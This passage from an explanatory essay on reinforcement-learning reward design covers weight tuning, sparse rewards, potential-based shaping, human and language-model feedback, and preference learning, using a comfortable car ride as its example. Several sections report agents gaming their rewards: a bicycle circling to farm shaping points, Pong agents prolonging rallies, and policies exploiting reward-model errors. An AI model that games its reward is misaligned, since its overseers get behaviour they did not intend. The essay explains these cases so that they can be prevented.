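Engineers can reply that they often succeed by adjusting their rewards until the robot works. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes practical rewards for walking as weighted sums of hand-picked terms, and reinforcement learning now produces walking controllers that run on real robots, including humanoids.

Walking suits this approach because a robot that falls usually does so within seconds, a sensor can detect the fall, and a simulator can run thousands of attempts. Tuning should also work for a comfortable ride if the reward already contains the right quantities and the designer can get passengers' reactions to each new version. Tuning is much less promising when the designer doesn't know which quantity is missing.

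Even with the right quantities, tuning is laborious. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of landings and were shown which landing in each pair an expert preferred. After every change of weights, they saw the new returns for both landings in each pair. Six of them also saw a score for how well the returns matched the expert's choices. Without ties, this score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, so a reward that matches 12 of 15 choices scores 0.6.

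| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of weight changes | 50 | 44 |
| Landing success of the trained agents | 20% | 63% |

After about 50 changes each, the group without the score produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad only a fifth of the time. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one person's reward worked perfectly and the other four failed completely. With such small groups, the size of the score's benefit is uncertain, but the task was clearly difficult. Muslimani and colleagues had also made it easier by assuming that the eight quantities were sufficient, so nobody had to discover a missing term.

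Participants in that study got their feedback at once because they didn't train an agent after each change. Training is usually the slowest part. In Booth and colleagues' small grid, training one agent with a modern algorithm took 3 to 11 minutes, so training 50 versions one after another would take about 2.5 to 9 hours. Language models can write and revise the rewards instead, but agents still have to be trained on them. In one run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights and seldom changed the reward's structure. Adjusting the weights can correct a wrong one but won't add a missing comfort term.

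Tuning also covers only the situations the designer tests. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for situations in which a reward might fail. In one that it found, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although the situation counted as easy by simple measures of difficulty. The experiment used simulated designers, so it doesn't show how much time the method would save a person. A failure can also appear only after longer training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train their final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, and in the Atari game that Pan and colleagues used, longer training eventually made the behaviour worse.

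Testing a reward for comfort requires passengers as well as computer time. Trying fifty versions of a reward on ten-minute rides would take one passenger more than eight hours, and the passenger might get used to the car during that time. The stopping car needs far fewer tests because it has only one unknown weight, which a passenger could set by choosing among a few stops. But this works only if the designer already knows that discomfort depends on the square of the deceleration.

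## How rare reward slows learning

Even if a reward ranks every behaviour correctly, an agent that hardly ever receives it may learn almost nothing. This sparsity is a separate problem from subjectivity, because a reward can have either one without the other.

| | A rule settles the score | A person's experience settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| One signal at the end | A win at chess | One rating after a taxi ride |
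| A signal at every step | Distance to a goal | A slider that the passenger moves during the ride |

Learning from a passenger's rating is slow because the rating is rare, not because it is subjective. Chess is also hard to learn from wins alone, even though the result is objective. A slider is as subjective as a rating, but replacing the rating with one helps because the passenger can move it within a second or two of a corner they disliked.

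### A lock with twenty presses

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a fixed order. An agent makes 20 presses per attempt and receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so pressing at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt receives 0, even one with 19 correct presses.

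Now suppose the agent also gets a small reward for each press that continues the correct sequence. The best policy stays the same, but the rewards stop at the first wrong press, so the agent can infer that the other button is right for that position. It has an even chance of guessing each new position correctly, so it needs 11 attempts on average and never more than 21. Most agents adjust their estimates gradually and would need several tries at each position, or tens of attempts in total.

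Random pressing is an especially bad way to search because each extra press doubles the number of possible sequences. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that theorists have designed better algorithms, which give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. If the lock clicked after every correct press, an agent that looked for new click counts could open it within 21 attempts, even if the clicks earned no reward. But in the worst case, even the best general-purpose method must visit every state at least once. A car has far too many combinations of speed, position and traffic for that, which is probably why engineers prefer to build hints into the reward.

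### Which action earned the reward

Once the agent has found a reward, it has to work out which of its earlier actions produced it, a problem called credit assignment. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. When the lock first opens, only the 20th press gets credit, because the other presses led to states whose estimates were still zero. The 19th press gets credit the next time the agent reaches the last position, and so on back to the start.

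An agent that guesses wherever its estimates are equal takes 2²⁰ + 2¹⁹ + … + 2 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million, to learn to open a clicking lock. The first success takes about half of these, so credit assignment doubles the learning time. An agent that stores its first success and updates the estimates from the last press to the first avoids the roughly one million attempts after that.

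Ratings are harder to attribute to particular actions because they are noisy and many things vary during a ride. Suppose a ride has 20 stops, and the car makes each one gentle or harsh at random. Each harsh stop lowers the rating by 0.2 points, and the passenger's mood adds random variation with a standard deviation of one point. Measuring the effect of a harsh stop at one junction, with a standard error of 0.1 points, takes about 480 rides. If the designer assumes that a harsh stop matters equally at every junction, the car can compare rides by their number of harsh stops and reach the same precision in about 20 rides.

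Learning from sparse rewards takes longer when the rewards are subjective, because a computer can simulate chess games quickly but a passenger needs ten minutes to experience a ten-minute ride. If an agent learned from one rating per ride and needed 100,000 rides, passengers would spend about 16,700 hours in the car, or more than eight years of full-time work. A slider read once a second would give 600 readings per ride. Neighbouring readings mostly repeat each other, so they carry less information than 600 separate ratings, but the agent would need far fewer rides.

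### Hints that leave the task unchanged

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but careless ones change what the agent learns. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it can earn more than 100 without ever arriving. The slides also quote researchers whose simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

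The remedy is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising that state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these extra rewards add the following to the return:

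[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens to every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, the first term disappears. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this term also shrinks to zero in a run that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the run started, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other added reward is safe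 in every environment.

For the lock, the potential could be n/20 after n correct presses, and zero after a mistake or at the end. Without discounting, each correct press then earns 0.05, and a wrong press subtracts everything earned so far. The 20th correct press earns 1 for opening the lock and loses the potential of 0.95, so it also earns 0.05 overall. A successful attempt still totals 1 and a failed one 0, but the reward for success is now spread evenly over the 20 presses.

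The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that with this potential, the best long-term action also brings the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to trace a reward back through many steps. A designer who knew this potential would already have solved the task, but an approximation can help.

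Even the ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping a Q-learning agent's reward with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the agent's initial estimates. Experience later corrects these estimates, and how well the potential works depends on the estimates it was added to.

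Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned the route quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on the route after 100,000 steps. With this potential, a correct move earns 0 and a wrong move earns less. If the estimates start at 1, every move earns less than estimated, so the agent keeps trying the others. If they start at −1, a wrong move may earn more than estimated, which leads the agent to repeat it.

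### Why safe shaping cannot add comfort

The guarantee that makes this kind of shaping safe also prevents it from adding a missing criterion. In the earlier example of the stopping car, the late stop had a discounted return of 0.61 and the even stop 0.50. Both began in the same state, so shaping would add −Φ(s₀) to each, and the late stop would still lead by 0.11 whatever the potential was. A designer might try a potential that falls as the car brakes harder. Without a discount, the car would then lose reward when it applied the brakes and get all of it back when it released them. (With a discount, small payments during the braking make up the difference.)

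Müller and Kudenko similarly conclude that shaping can't give an agent a reason to finish at the goal if the original reward doesn't. The penalty on squared deceleration did make the even stop score higher, because it doesn't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It changed the task, which a designer who has left out comfort needs to do. But no theorem then guarantees that the designer has chosen the right penalty.

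Newer systems use models to supply the hints. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to provide the potential for tasks with a sparse goal. The model's wrong guesses don't change the best policy, which is reassuring when the robot only has to reach the goal. But if the same model judged how natural a gait looked, its good judgements wouldn't change the best policy either. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes rewards that don't follow the potential-based formula. These rewards could therefore add a criterion, but they could also do harm, for instance by rewarding the agent at every step and so encouraging it to finish late.

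Some methods make other hints safe by phasing them out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that shrinks the extra reward to nothing by the end of training. It was developed in response to an earlier method that converted any reward into a potential but could change the best policy. Phasing out suits a hint about how to open a lock, but not a comfort penalty, because by the time the car carried passengers, its reward would no longer favor gentle braking.

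### How much a good hint saves

According to Gupta and colleagues, engineers rarely use shaping with a guarantee and mostly rely on hints that might bias the result. They analysed a way of using hints only to guide exploration, while the original reward still defines the task. The designer estimates the best possible return from each state, accurate to within a factor β. The algorithm uses this estimate to scale exploration bonuses and to cap the agent's own estimates. If the cap shows that an action can't match the best alternative, the agent soon stops taking it and doesn't need to explore states it can reach only through that action. Their bound on the reward lost during learning therefore depends mainly on how many states the hint doesn't rule out.

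They tested this in simulated mazes. In one, the agent started in the middle with the goal on the left, and the hints let it ignore most of the right-hand side. In a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way, the hints helped much less. Values of β up to 1.5 made little difference to learning, but much larger ones slowed it, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal. The researchers made their hints by distorting the correct values, which a real designer wouldn't know. The results show how the benefit depends on the quality of a hint, but not how good people's hints are.

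Even a crude hint about comfort could spare passengers many unpleasant rides. A rule that nobody enjoys braking at 8 m/s² would not help a car choose between 2 and 3 m/s², but the car could use its passengers' ratings for that choice.

### Treating a miss as a hit

Another remedy uses failed attempts as training examples. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to point A but leaves it at point B, so it gets no reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Bahrpeyma credits to Andrychowicz and others in 2017, stores the attempt as though B had been the goal. The software recalculates the reward for that goal, so the attempt becomes a successful example of pushing a block to B. If the agent's policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching B can help it reach A.

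This method requires a goal that the computer can check. It would work for "stop with a peak deceleration of 3 m/s²", because the log records the peak the car reached. A ride that a passenger rated 4 could also count as a successful attempt at a ride rated 4, but the software cannot determine what rating an unrated ride would have received. The method also requires that the outcomes the agent reaches provide information about the one it wants. A wrong sequence on the silent lock gives hardly any information about the right one.

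### Adding a person's feedback

People can also give hints while the agent trains. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the trainer hovers a mouse over a window, much like using the passenger's slider, to rate how well the agent is doing at each moment. The software shifts each rating by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds it to the environmental reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the trainer's feedback so it can take over when the trainer stops.

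Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithms each gave ten minutes of feedback per task, and the network then continued for another ten minutes. In one task, the agent had to find treasure in a maze it could only partly see, with a reward of 10 for the treasure and −1 for every step. In another, it had to catch a fleeing opponent, with the same rewards. The third was a bowling game that gave a reward after each roll.

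In the two maze tasks, agents with feedback had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without it, and matched its performance in half the time. They also beat an updated version of TAMER, which learns from feedback alone, by up to 40 percentage points on average across all 50 trainers. In bowling, where the reward was less sparse, the methods performed about equally. After two minutes of feedback, agents in the treasure maze were exploring faster than those without it, but the difference disappeared later in training. These results suggest that the trainers helped mainly by making up for the sparse reward.

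The researchers also trained agents with a hand-written dense reward, which rewarded agents for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer. They treat its results as an upper limit for human guidance, and the agents of the 15 trainers with the best scores on cognitive tests came closest to it. The formula therefore trained agents at least as well as people did, as expected when success means finding treasure. Like the original TAMER experiments, this experiment leaves open whether an agent would learn a style that only its trainer can judge.

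In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) used brain signals to help a simulated arm carry a block around an obstacle. The sparse reward was −0.05 per step, +10 at the goal and −5 for a collision. The shortest route took 33 to 41 steps, so random movement rarely succeeded. A classifier used the person's EEG to estimate whether each movement looked wrong, but its accuracy was only 55% to 73% for most people. The system therefore requested feedback only when it was uncertain, and kept a separate store of labels that agreed with its confident predictions. In simulations with 60% accurate feedback, about 80% of the labels in this store were correct.

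The arm used what it had learned from human feedback to choose its movements for the first fifth of the main training, and its own policy after that. It solved the task in most runs with simulated feedback, but struggled in most runs with the sparse reward alone. Real feedback from four of six people helped the arm learn faster. For the other two, the classifier was right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Each person spent 50 minutes in recorded sessions, 20 of them training the classifier.

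Of the two methods, only GUIDE lets a trainer add a criterion, because it makes feedback part of the reward. A trainer who disliked sudden turns could therefore change what the agent aims for. Wang and colleagues use feedback to find the goal, after which the sparse reward defines success. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a method by Lou and others that saves people's time by requesting help only when it finds discrepancies in the agent's value estimates. If it uses that help only to speed up learning, the sparse reward defines success there too. The newer EEG experiments described earlier instead keep the brain signal in the reward, so a systematic error in the signal could change the task as well as the speed of learning.

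### When the wrong reward is ahead

An agent can learn faster from a frequent proxy reward than from a rare reward for the real goal if both give clumsy behaviour low scores. For example, a car that lurches at random scores badly on both jerk and comfort, so reducing jerk improves both at first. But training on the proxy leads to a worse final policy if the policy that scores best on it is not the one that passengers want.

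Suppose a car that learns from one rating per ride would eventually score 95 out of 100 with passengers, while a car that learns from a penalty on jerk would reach only 70 but learn ten times as fast. After n rides, their scores are

ratings: 95(1 − e^(−n/10,000))

jerk penalty: 70(1 − e^(−n/1,000))

After 5,000 rides, the car trained on ratings scores 37 and the car trained with a jerk penalty scores nearly 70. The car trained on ratings takes the lead only after about 13,350 rides, or more than 2,200 hours at ten minutes each. A team that can run only 5,000 rides is better off with the jerk penalty, even though it's the wrong reward. A team that plans to train past 13,350 rides would choose the wrong reward if it based the decision on scores at 5,000.

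A dense reward doesn't always speed up learning, though. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding their robot arm for being close to the goal. This had worked for a wheeled robot in a simpler navigation task, but with the arm every run failed, a worse result than with the sparse reward. The computer measured the distance exactly, but the arm kept heading for the goal and never learned to get over the obstacle in between.

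The team could also train the car on the jerk penalty in a simulator, with no passengers, and then switch to ratings. Reaching a score of 90 from ratings alone takes about 29,400 rides. Starting from a score of 70 would reduce that to about 16,100, if the simulator training taught the car nothing it had to unlearn. Passengers would still have to spend nearly 2,700 hours rating rides one at a time.

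## What changes when the reward is learned from human judgements

Learning from passengers' ratings is slow because a person has to judge every ride. In preference learning, people judge only a small sample of behaviour, usually by comparing two clips instead of giving scores. A reward model fitted to their answers then scores everything else.

### From choices to a reward

Training repeats these steps:

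1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software cuts short clips from its trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The software fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the choices so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the model's predicted reward.
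5. The improved policy produces new clips for the person to compare.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The probability that the person chooses the first clip is then

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

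If the sums are 2 and 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the first clip. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters.

The software adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −ln(probability) for the choices people made. With sums of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the network more. If people preferred one clip to another 90 times out of 100, the loss would be lowest when the two sums differed by ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

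A reward model trained on human judgements still gives a single number per step, which usually depends only on the current state and action. People no longer have to know why they prefer one clip to another, which helps when a criterion is hard to specify. But the limits on Markov rewards still apply. If the state records only which leg is due to step, no number of labels can teach the model to rank both even gaits above both limps.

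Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. If both clips last two seconds, adding 0.1 to the reward for every second raises both sums equally, so the predicted choices don't change. For a taxi, that 0.1 could make a longer ride more rewarding than a shorter one. A designer can avoid this by also asking people to compare whole rides of different lengths.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

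Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly for simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. The paper's best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips and land upright each time. The researchers trained it with 900 comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds, which took less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves and published videos of the result, but didn't ask independent judges to rate it.

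"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which was hidden from the agent. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the hidden reward. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. Hired workers took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25.

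The agent sometimes learned more efficiently from people's choices than from the task's own reward. In a driving game, it rarely overtook another car by chance, but labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. A reward model trained on those choices gave the agent frequent feedback. Preference learning can therefore help when rewards are sparse, as well as when criteria are hard to write down.

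*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels in two ways. The agent first explores without a task, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, the software also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, so the agent can keep learning from it. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons. The comparison with the earlier 900 isn't controlled, because the two teams used different algorithms and each judged its own backflips.

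Lee and colleagues also found that a simulated two-legged robot earned the maximum score on a benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both. The researchers supplied these labels too, and they describe the new walk as more natural without reporting anyone else's opinion. Their quantitative tests, like those for the acrobatic drone, used synthetic labels, here based on the benchmark's own reward.

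### Language models as judges of a gait

A language model can make the comparisons instead of a person. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, a written description of the behaviour they wanted from a four-legged robot. The model compared pairs of trajectories using tables of numbers rather than videos. The tables included data such as the robot's speed, height and tilt, and which feet were touching the ground. The software fitted a reward model to these comparisons and added the predicted reward to a hand-written one. Labelling for a full training run cost about $3.

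At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot took 2.78 steps per second when trained on the hand-written reward alone, 4.54 with an instruction to step quickly, and 1.67 with an instruction to step slowly. The simulated robot also learned a full backflip, whereas agents trained on the hand-written reward, or on one written by Eureka, turned only about 50 degrees on average. All the agents had help during training, including jumping practice and a lighter body.

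Nobody rated these movements. Jian and colleagues counted steps, measured the angle of rotation, and calculated how closely the robot followed a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two back feet. Their error measure is the average of

|front left − front right| + |rear left − rear right|

where each foot counts as 1 on the ground and 0 in the air. A designer could subtract this error from an environmental reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a bounding gait needs a learned one. It does suggest that a language model can be better at recognising a gait than at writing a reward for it, because the robot trained with Eureka's code synchronised only its back feet.

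The judge also had only information that a formula could use. GPT-4o mini may have learned what people write about natural gaits, but it can't tell from foot contacts how the robot looks to someone standing beside it. The step counts don't show whether its choices match those of human observers, so that would have to be tested.

### From a complaint to reward code

Other systems use people's words to write the reward. In *ROSETTA* (2026), Srivastava, Wang and colleagues asked hired annotators to watch a simulated robot arm and type what they wanted it to do next. One language model interpreted the request and split the task into stages, and another wrote the reward code. One annotator complained that the robot was much too fast. This subjective complaint became an ordinary environmental reward that subtracted 0.5 whenever a recorded speed exceeded 0.02.

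Annotators requested changes such as smoother movement, and one wanted the robot to slow down because it was stressful to watch. After each request, the annotator chose a favourite from videos of the newly trained policies and rated it. Annotators were more satisfied than before in 86% of 116 cases.

Many of the requests behind the 86% were about where to put a ball or a cube, which is easier to specify than a pleasant way of moving. Annotators were told to accept some jitter unless they specifically wanted a steadier arm, and not to make requests that depended on earlier states, such as pausing above the ball before continuing, because the reward code had no record of them. Srivastava and colleagues report much higher satisfaction than with Eureka and a similar system, but they gave those systems only one round of feedback, and both were designed for several. The systems did about equally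 well on requests that only corrected how the robot performed the same task.

Only 66% of the policies that annotators chose had the highest success rate among the options, so selecting by success rate would have given a different policy about a third of the time. One annotator, who had asked the robot to push a ball along the table, chose a gentle push that never reached the target over policies that picked the ball up and placed it there. The choice showed that pushing mattered more than the final position, which the written request hadn't made clear.

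| | Source of the judgements | Measure of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | The researchers, 900 comparisons | The researchers' own viewing |
| Lee and colleagues, two-legged walk | The researchers, 200 comparisons | The researchers' own viewing |
| Jian and colleagues, gaits | A language model | Foot contacts and step counts |
| Srivastava and colleagues, robot arm | Hired annotators, 116 requests | The annotators' ratings, and success rates |

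Newer work combines these approaches. In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written comments into labels for individual states, then fit a reward model to the labels. They report that, in tests with people, their method needed fewer interactions than other methods and closely approximated the reward function. This accuracy can be measured only against an existing reward function, so it isn't evidence of how well the method learns a criterion that nobody has written down. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the CARD system can revise reward code without training a new agent after every revision, which removes the slowest part of tuning.

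Reward code can only use quantities that the simulator makes available. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, warns that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if those quantities leave out something important. A language model can also choose the wrong target. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), one wrote a walking reward that penalised speeds above 1 m/s and standing taller than 1.2 m, although neither was a mistake in the task. The method keeps the initial reward fixed and learns a correction from people's preferences. A good initial reward reduces the number of preference labels needed, but this one slowed learning because the correction first had to cancel its errors.

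### Remembering the earlier jolt

A person who watches a clip from start to finish may judge the end differently because of the beginning, and one memorable moment can outweigh the rest. The usual model allows for neither, because it gives each step a Markov reward and adds them up with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the sum with

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

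Each reward r depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and each weight w depends on the whole clip. So a second jolt can count more than the first, and a frightening moment can count more than a dull minute.

Three kinds of reward model were trained on the same human comparisons, and each was used to train agents from recorded data. The agents were then scored with the tasks' hand-written rewards or success rates.

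| Average score | Mazes | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Markov reward model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Older model with memory | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The new model beat the Markov model on 10 of the 12 data sets. But with the robot arm, the older model with memory did worse than the Markov model, so adding memory isn't enough by itself. The scores measure whether the agents completed their tasks, not whether people preferred how they moved.

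The agent is also trained on only part of the fitted model. It receives the rewards r but not the weights w, because each weight depends on the whole clip, including steps that haven't happened yet. If people's choices depended on one terrible moment and the model expressed this mainly through w, the agent's rewards would leave out most of that effect.

Memory seems to matter for gaits as well. Jian and colleagues' reward model, which used the last eight steps, could control the robot's stepping rate and teach it the backflip, while a simpler model without memory failed at both. The simpler model also used a different kind of network, so its lack of memory may not fully explain the failure. For comfort, a designer can give both the reward model and the agent a record of recent jolts and check whether this improves predictions of passengers' choices.

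### Judging the ride or the driver

People might not add up rewards at all. They might ask how much better the agent could have done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less regret. In a predictable environment without discounting,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

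where V is the best return that the agent could still earn from a state.

Suppose a car is 60 seconds from its destination and earns −1 per second until it arrives. In one 10-second clip it drives towards the destination, and in another it drives away. Both clips have a summed reward of −10, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the first clip ends with the car 50 seconds away, so its regret is −60 − (−10 − 50) = 0. The second ends with the car 70 seconds away, so its regret is −60 − (−10 − 70) = 20. Most people would surely prefer the first clip, which has the lower regret.

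In tests with human preferences, the regret model described people's choices better than summed reward did. The researchers left tests with deep learning for later work.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but engineers fit a model that assumes they judge by summed reward. The network then learns how much worse each action is than the best one. In the example, the network gives 0 per second for driving towards the destination and −2 for driving away. This equals the original reward plus the ideal potential, so an exact fit would leave the best policy unchanged and make that policy easier to learn.

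A fitted network isn't exact, though. If it mistakenly gives 0.01 per second for circling a block, the car can earn more by circling forever than by arriving. The learned numbers also depend on the map. After a road closes, −1 per second is still the right reward, but taking the old road to the destination should no longer score 0.

How a passenger's choice between rides relates to comfort depends on the question asked. A passenger whose car brakes hard for a child may feel terrible and still think that the car did the right thing. The passenger's answer probably reflects regret if the designer asks which car drove better, but may be closer to a sum of sensations if the designer asks which ride felt better. The designer should therefore ask the question that matches the criterion, then test both the regret model and the summed-sensation model on choices held back from fitting.

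### Pooling passengers who disagree

A reward model that learns from many people usually treats their answers as if they came from one person. Suppose 70% of passengers slightly prefer a brisk ride and 30% strongly prefer a gentle one, with these ratings out of ten:

| | 70% of passengers | 30% of passengers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk ride | 6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Gentle ride | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |

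The gentle ride has the higher average rating. But if everyone chooses their favourite, 70% of the labels go to the brisk ride, and the model gives it a reward 0.85 higher. A comparison records which ride someone prefers but not by how much. Random errors carry some information about the size of the preference, since people make more mistakes when two rides feel alike, but too little to reverse the result here. If each passenger chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own ratings, 51% of choices would still go to the brisk ride.

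The result can also depend on which rides the designer asks people to compare, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose 60% of passengers rank the rides, from best to worst, as brisk, gentle, very slow, while 40% rank them gentle, very slow, brisk. If the designer asks only about the brisk and gentle rides, the brisk one wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If the designer asks about all three pairs equally often, the brisk ride wins 60% of the time against each of the others. The gentle ride wins 40% of the time against the brisk one and 100% against the very slow one, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward.

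Human labels did slightly worse than synthetic ones on most Atari games, and Christiano and colleagues mention inconsistency between workers labelling the same task as one possible reason. Those workers were all judging progress in a game with an official score. People would probably disagree more about comfort.

The best remedy is to give the model each passenger's identity along with their choices. A separate neural network for every passenger would need too many labels, but passengers can share most of a model. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a network turns each trajectory into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on a written description of the task. A designer could use the same structure with weights for each passenger. Everyone's choices would then help train the features, and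 each new passenger would only need to make enough choices to set their own weights.

With a good formula, very few choices can be enough to estimate the unknown weights. The stopping car had one, w, for discomfort. If w lies between 0.01 and 0.3, the designer can offer two stops that a passenger with w in the middle of that range (on a logarithmic scale) would like equally. The real passenger's choice then shows which half of the range contains w, and the designer can repeat the process with that half. Five consistent choices would narrow w to within about 11% and the preferred braking to within about 4%. Real passengers would need to make more choices because they sometimes contradict themselves.

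Personal weights don't help when several people share a vehicle. A bus drives the same way for everyone on board, so its operator must decide whether to follow the majority, maximise average comfort or protect the passenger who suffers most. Comparisons can inform that decision, but the operator should make it deliberately rather than let it follow from the choice of loss function.

### When the policy finds the model's mistakes

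A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like the clips it learned from, but training pushes the policy towards whatever gets the highest predicted reward. Suppose the model is nearly perfect on ordinary rides but wrongly gives a huge reward to one ride in 10,000. A search that tries 10 rides at random has a 0.1% chance of finding that error, while a search that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find it.

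Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected labels only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The model had learned only part of the real reward from the early clips. Similarly, when Jian and colleagues trained their model on trajectories from the whole of training instead of the latest ones, a pair of simulated hands got better at pouring water from a kettle, but their success rate then fell to 20%. The researchers suspect that misleading rewards destabilised the training.

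The main remedy is to keep asking for judgements as the policy changes, so that people see any new ways it exploits the reward model. Developers can also train several reward models and treat rewards as unreliable where the models disagree, as the acrobatic-drone researchers did. This catches only some errors, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which clips people should compare next. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, choosing clips by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random.

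Sometimes the model learns the wrong reason for a choice. If all the smooth rides in the clips are also slow, the labels fit a preference for slowness as well as they fit one for smoothness, and the agent may learn to move very slowly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning* lets people add a reason to their choice, such as that one trajectory avoids collisions, and uses a language model to turn the reason into numbers for training. A designer could also slow down some rough rides and speed up some smooth ones, so that smoothness and slowness are no longer correlated.

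Firm limits on acceleration and jerk restrict the harm an undiscovered error in the learned reward can do. Before release, people who supplied none of the labels should judge the final behaviour, because a high predicted reward could come from either a good ride or an exploited error in the reward model.

### Watching a ride and feeling it

Most preference learning uses human judgements of video. Video is the right evidence for whether a gait looks natural or a robot looks steady to an onlooker, if the camera shows what an onlooker would see. But someone watching a clip of a car doesn't feel it brake, and may judge the ride by how far the front dips or how close the next car looks. A model that predicted these judgements perfectly would predict how comfortable the ride looks rather than how comfortable it feels.

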